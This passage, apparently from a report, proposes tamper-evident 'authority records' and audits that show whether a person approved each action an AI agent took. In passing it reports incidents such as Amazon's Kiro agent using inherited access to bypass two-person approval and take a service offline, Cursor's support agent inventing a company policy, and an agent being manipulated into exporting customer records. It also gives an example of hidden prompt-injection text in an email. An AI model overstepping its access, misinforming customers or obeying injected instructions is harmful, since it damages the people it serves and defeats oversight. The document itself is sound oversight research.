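The category behind that number includes every case in which people couldn't tell where information came from, whether a system had generated or retrieved it, or whether a human had checked it. Only the last of these concerns approval, so the number is not a count of missing approvals. In one incident, ChatGPT invented Guardian articles and attributed them to real reporters. In 184 of the 224 incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and the typical problem was a text with a false source, not an agent acting unseen.

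Another incident in the category bears more directly on who decided. Amazon created product listings for independent retailers by copying from their websites without their knowledge. The listings looked normal to shoppers, and nothing showed that the retailers had never approved them.

The counts describe what journalists and others reported, so they don't show how common any failure is. Wang and colleagues point out that neither database records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it had taken since a person last intervened, or whether there was an approval step.

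### A proposed authority record

The specification below is a proposal. It combines features of existing systems, but no standards body has adopted it and nobody has tested it as a whole.

A gateway between the agent and its tools would write the record, not the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar program that checks every action and can send a lawful but consequential one to a person for review. The program records each decision, even if the action doesn't go ahead. The proposed gateway should do the same, because no one can tell from a log without refusals whether an approver ever rejects an action.

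Suppose the dental practice's agent proposes a £60 refund to Mr Okafor and the receptionist accepts it. The record would contain these fields:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | What changed, for whom and by how much | £60 to Mr Okafor's card, once, and one apology email |
| State | One of the five states | Approved |
| Approver | The person, their role and how the software recognised them | Dana Reyes, receptionist, fingerprint on a work phone |
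| Times | When the agent asked, the person decided and the gateway acted | 10:12, 10:14 and 10:15 on 7 December 2026 |
| What the approver saw | An exact copy of the screen | The approval card and the second draft of the email |
| Permission relied on | The wording and version of the rule, and who set it | "Reception may refund cancelled appointments up to £100", version 3, practice manager |
| Source of the instruction | A person, a rule or something the agent read | A cancellation in the practice's calendar |
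| Link to the previous record | A digest of the entry before it | A code that would no longer match if anyone changed that entry |

The permission matters even for an approved action, because Reyes's click means little if receptionists aren't allowed to issue refunds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also records the source of the instruction, which helps to expose manipulation. If a patient's email contains hidden text telling the agent to refund £500, the record would show that the instruction came from the email and not from the practice.

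*ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) describes a similar record for AI agents that work with maps and location data. For each authorisation, the software stores the person's identity or role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence the person viewed and the version of the plan they authorised. If the plan later fails, the software creates a new version and keeps the old one. An investigator can therefore see whether the plan that ran was the one the person authorised.

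ANASSA also distinguishes actions that policy permits automatically from those that need a person, much like the distinction between "permitted in advance" and "approved". It has no state for an action that is later found to be unauthorised, and no display for bystanders. Papantoniou and Hilton demonstrate the design by working through an invented task on paper (finding facilities within 5 km of a flood warning), so it is unknown how well people would use the record.

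*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) states that even an unaltered record of a human approval does not establish that the approval was legally valid, that the person understood the consequences, or that there was no other discussion outside the log.

### Rules for setting and changing the state

1. The gateway sets the state when it carries out the action. Neither the agent nor a person can type it in.
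2. The gateway enters "directed" only if a person specified the content, and "approved" only if the action matches what the approver saw.
3. "Permitted in advance" requires a rule that covers this kind of action. If there is no such rule, the gateway holds the action and asks.
4. The approver must be a person, and the agent must not be able to approve anything through that person's account.
5. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the state is "undetermined".
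6. A later review can add a finding, such as "unauthorised", but it can't make an action "approved".
7. Nobody overwrites an entry. A correction is a new entry with its own author, time and reason.

In Philadelphia, the requirement for a rule would have made the gateway stop before the tip went out, because Anthropic's instructions did not mention forms. The requirement would also produce more prompts, which people tend to approve without reading, so operators would need to write reasonably broad rules for routine work. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of four British regulators, similarly recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person.

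The rule about accounts responds to an incident that Wang and colleagues describe. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated a software environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

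The agent also shouldn't decide whether it needs approval. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) defines three tiers. Reversible tasks such as summarising run without approval, medium-impact actions need an analyst's countersignature, and the most serious actions need a named approver and a written justification. The main agent chooses the tier, and the software logs the choice and the reason. An agent that underestimates the severity of an action could therefore skip an approval it needs. Using fixed rules in the gateway to assign the tier would be cruder but safer.

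### What each audience would see

Before the refund, the receptionist would see its effect, the recipient, the amount and any limit. The limit would be marked as either enforced by software or only an instruction to the agent. Co-workers would see the state, the person responsible and the wording of the rule at the time. An investigator with a valid reason could open the whole record.

Mr Okafor would get a sentence in plain language, along with the practice's phone number and a reference number:

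| State | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Directed | "Our receptionist decided what this message says, and an AI system sent it." |
| Approved | "An AI system wrote this message, and a member of our staff approved it." |
| Permitted in advance | "An AI system sent this message under our practice's rules. Nobody here saw it first." |
| Unauthorised | "On Tuesday our AI system emailed your employer without our permission." |
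| Undetermined | "We can't establish whether anyone here approved this message." |

The "unauthorised" sentence would normally arrive later as a correction. The "approved" sentence deliberately doesn't claim that anyone read or checked the message.

A missing label would not indicate whether a person had approved the email, unlike a missing notice under California's law. If a software fault dropped the label, the patient would be uninformed but not misled. However, a missing label would no longer reassure anyone, even when a person wrote the email without AI.

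Operators should publish how often they use "undetermined". Otherwise a careless or dishonest operator could put every embarrassing action in that category.

### Comparison with IEEE 7001-2021

The engineering association IEEE (2021) has a standard with a similar aim, IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the wider public, certifiers, investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, though the wording of the final standard may differ. For each level, an assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has the required feature.

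At the lowest level for the public and bystanders, a system must identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. In one worked example, an imaginary robot teddy bear passes the lowest level by announcing that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. The announcement helps a child's visitor, but like Linear's badge, it doesn't show whether a person approved anything.

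Investigators get more information. Level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's outputs, level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. User commands would help an investigator identify directed actions. But Winfield and colleagues don't mention approvals or standing permissions in their summary of the levels, so an investigator might be unable to distinguish between the other states.

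A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. A robot that came with a user manual but told bystanders nothing would comply. The drafters accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and want assessors to state the level for each group.

The proposal borrows the idea of separate requirements for separate audiences. But a test that only checks whether a label is present would pass one that is wrong. An auditor must also check whether labels are true, whether readers understand them and whether approvers notice mistakes.

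### Comparing labels with logs

To test whether labels are true, an auditor takes a random sample of actions and uses the logs to determine whether each was autonomous or human-approved, without looking at its label. The auditor then compares each finding with the label and counts any mismatch as a false label.

The sample should come from outside the operator's own records, because an action that nobody recorded can't turn up in a sample of records. Brömme proposes a simple measure of this problem:

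C = M / N

N is the number of events that should be in the log according to an independent source, and M is the number of those that are in it. If the practice's email provider counts 5,000 messages from the agent and the log contains 4,900 of them, C (M/N) is 0.98. The other 100 are undetermined until someone explains them. If the auditor had taken N from the log itself, C would have been 1. Even a C of 1 based on an independent count wouldn't prove that the log is complete, since the agent might have used a second email account that the auditor didn't know about.

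In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) show how much an auditor could reconstruct from OpenClaw, the program that ran the Rathbun agent. They installed it on a virtual Linux computer, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. They then compared successive copies to find which files each task had changed. The best evidence was in the session transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the agent's use of tools and some of the model's reasoning.

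They suggest sorting actions into four classes, which only partly match the authority states:

| Class in the OpenClaw study | Possible authority states |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed by the user | Usually directed |
| Derived from an ambiguous instruction | Approved, permitted in advance or unauthorised |
| Initiated by the agent | Approved, permitted in advance or unauthorised |
| Indeterminate | Undetermined |

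The classes describe where an action came from, while the states also depend on whether someone had allowed it. An auditor therefore needs the operator's rules and approval records as well as the transcripts.

Transcripts can also mislead auditors. An OpenClaw agent can start a subagent to handle part of a task, and the subagent's transcript may label the first agent's instructions as coming from the "user". An auditor who took that label literally would record the agent's instructions as a person's.

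A person's reply can be ambiguous too. If an agent asks a customer about changing a date and the customer answers "Tuesday", they may be choosing a day or authorising the change. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which proposes standard labels for the steps in an agent's log, uses one label for all requests of this kind because they often can't be told apart in logs. It warns that the label doesn't establish that the customer explicitly authorised the action.

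Gruber and Hilgert found several gaps that no auditor could fill afterwards:

- OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model had in front of it when it acted.
- Its runtime logs last only about 24 hours, far too short for a case like the Philadelphia tip.
- Many model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may leave out what actually influenced it.
- Repeating a task doesn't reproduce the evidence. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a text file.

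The study covers only files on disk, from one version of the software on one operating system. The short-lived runtime logs are still useful while they exist, because an action that appears in them but not in the transcript may mean that someone tampered with the transcript.

### How many actions to check

Suppose the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen "approved" actions and finds no false label. If the true share of false labels is p, the probability of this result is

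(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The auditor looks for the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor checks a random sample of 300 actions labeled "approved" and finds no false labels, the error rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the agent has taken 100,000 such actions, up to about 1,000 could be falsely labeled, though the real number could be zero. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 actions and again find no false labels. A single false label among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

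The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false label in the sample. If poor logs mean the auditor would catch only 80 percent of the false labels, the limit rises from 0.99 to about 1.24 percent.

A random sample can also miss the actions that matter most. If one in a hundred approved actions is a refund, a sample of 300 will contain about three. The auditor should sample refunds separately, along with other actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

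### Testing whether readers understand the label

A true label is of little use if readers misunderstand it, as many volunteers misunderstood the Mercedes dashboard. To test the practice's labels, researchers could give 300 patients one message each and ask, "Did anyone at the practice agree to this particular message before it went out?" The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

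| Label | "Yes" | "No" | "Can't tell" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 90 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Permitted in advance | 35 | 55 | 10 | No |
| None | 60 | 5 | 35 | Can't tell |

Overall, 180 of the 300 patients, or 60 percent, would be right. But 35 of the 100 patients who read "Nobody here saw it first" would still believe somebody had approved the message, which is the most serious mistake. The operator should rewrite that label before working on the one for approved messages. The 60 patients who assumed approval when there was no label would be a reason to explain the system more widely.

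The researchers should also ask whose position the message represents. Wang and colleagues describe a support agent at the software company Cursor that signed its replies "Sam". It told customers that a login fault came from a company policy, but no such policy existed. Customers took this for an official statement, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

Patients in a test read more carefully than they would on a busy morning, so the results would probably be better than in everyday use. Repeating the test with patients who have received labelled messages for several months would show whether they still notice the labels.

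### Testing whether approvers catch mistakes

An operator's "approved" labels could all be true even if its approvers accept every request. To test for this, an auditor can plant faulty requests among the real ones, such as a refund to the wrong customer with the same name, and count how many the approvers refuse. The gateway must block the planted requests whatever the approver clicks, so that nobody loses money.

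If approvers caught 48 of 60 planted errors, the detection rate would be 80 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 88 percent. The errors should vary in difficulty, since a mistaken refund of £6,000 is much easier to spot than a refund to the wrong patient with the same name. Approvers should know that tests take place, but knowing this may make them more careful than usual, especially if planted errors are much more common than real ones.

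The auditor should also test whether an approval prompt appears at all. Wang and colleagues report that someone induced a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. There was no approval step before the export. A test that only measured how carefully people read prompts would have missed the missing step.

A poor result may be due to too many requests or a screen that hides the important detail, rather than lazy approvers. The operator should fix these problems first and then repeat the test.

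### Operator privacy

The most obvious objection to detailed authority records is privacy. The practice's records would show which patients had missed appointments or owed money, and how quickly each receptionist clicked "approve". *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) warns that whoever collects data about agents could sell it or use it for surveillance. It suggests requiring such data collection mainly in high-stakes areas like finance and law, and collecting less detail. It may be enough to record that an agent used a certain tool, without recording what it typed.

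The proposal can partly meet this objection because it gives different people different amounts of information. A patient learns that a member of staff approved a message but not who, as with Britain's NPEX code for trades. Auditors can report how well a team caught planted errors without ranking its members.

The full records can stay with the practice. Each day it would send only a digest of them to an outside timestamping service, which would expose later changes but reveal nothing about the patients. The practice should first add a random value to each record, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and use the digest to confirm the guess.

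Privacy still limits how long the practice can keep patients' messages, and once it deletes a text, an investigator can't check what the receptionist saw. Six months might be a reasonable minimum for routine messages, since it is more than twice the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the tip. The practice would need to keep records of payments and medical messages longer.

### Dishonest operators

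An operator could also fake the records. It could leave out actions it wants to hide, backdate a permission written after the action, or have a script click "approve".

Backdating is the easiest of these to prevent, because an outside timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. A rule that first appears in Wednesday's digest is poor evidence of what the agent was allowed to do on Tuesday. Independent counts from banks and email providers can reveal missing actions. A script that issues approvals in place of a person is harder to detect if the operator controls the approver's device, although approvals that arrive every two seconds all night would be suspicious.

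None of these checks can prove that an entry was true when someone made it. Brömme therefore recommends separating the people and software that keep the evidence from those that run the agent. A small organisation could approximate this with separate keys or an outside auditor who can read the log but not change it. The outsider and the operator can still fake a record, but only if they cooperate.

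Some operators won't keep records, particularly people who run agents on their own computers. Chan suggests that service providers could demand proof, so that a bank, for example, would accept only agents with a digital signature that identifies them. Operators who want to use the bank would then have a reason to cooperate. Chan also warns that providers might shut out every agent that doesn't come from an approved company, including ones that would serve their users better.

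A public blog has no such gatekeeper. Rathbun's operator could have published the same attack without any label, and Shambaugh would still have had to judge from the timing and the text whether a human had approved it. The proposal would help him only indirectly. If honest operators routinely kept records, an operator who couldn't produce any would reasonably draw more suspicion.
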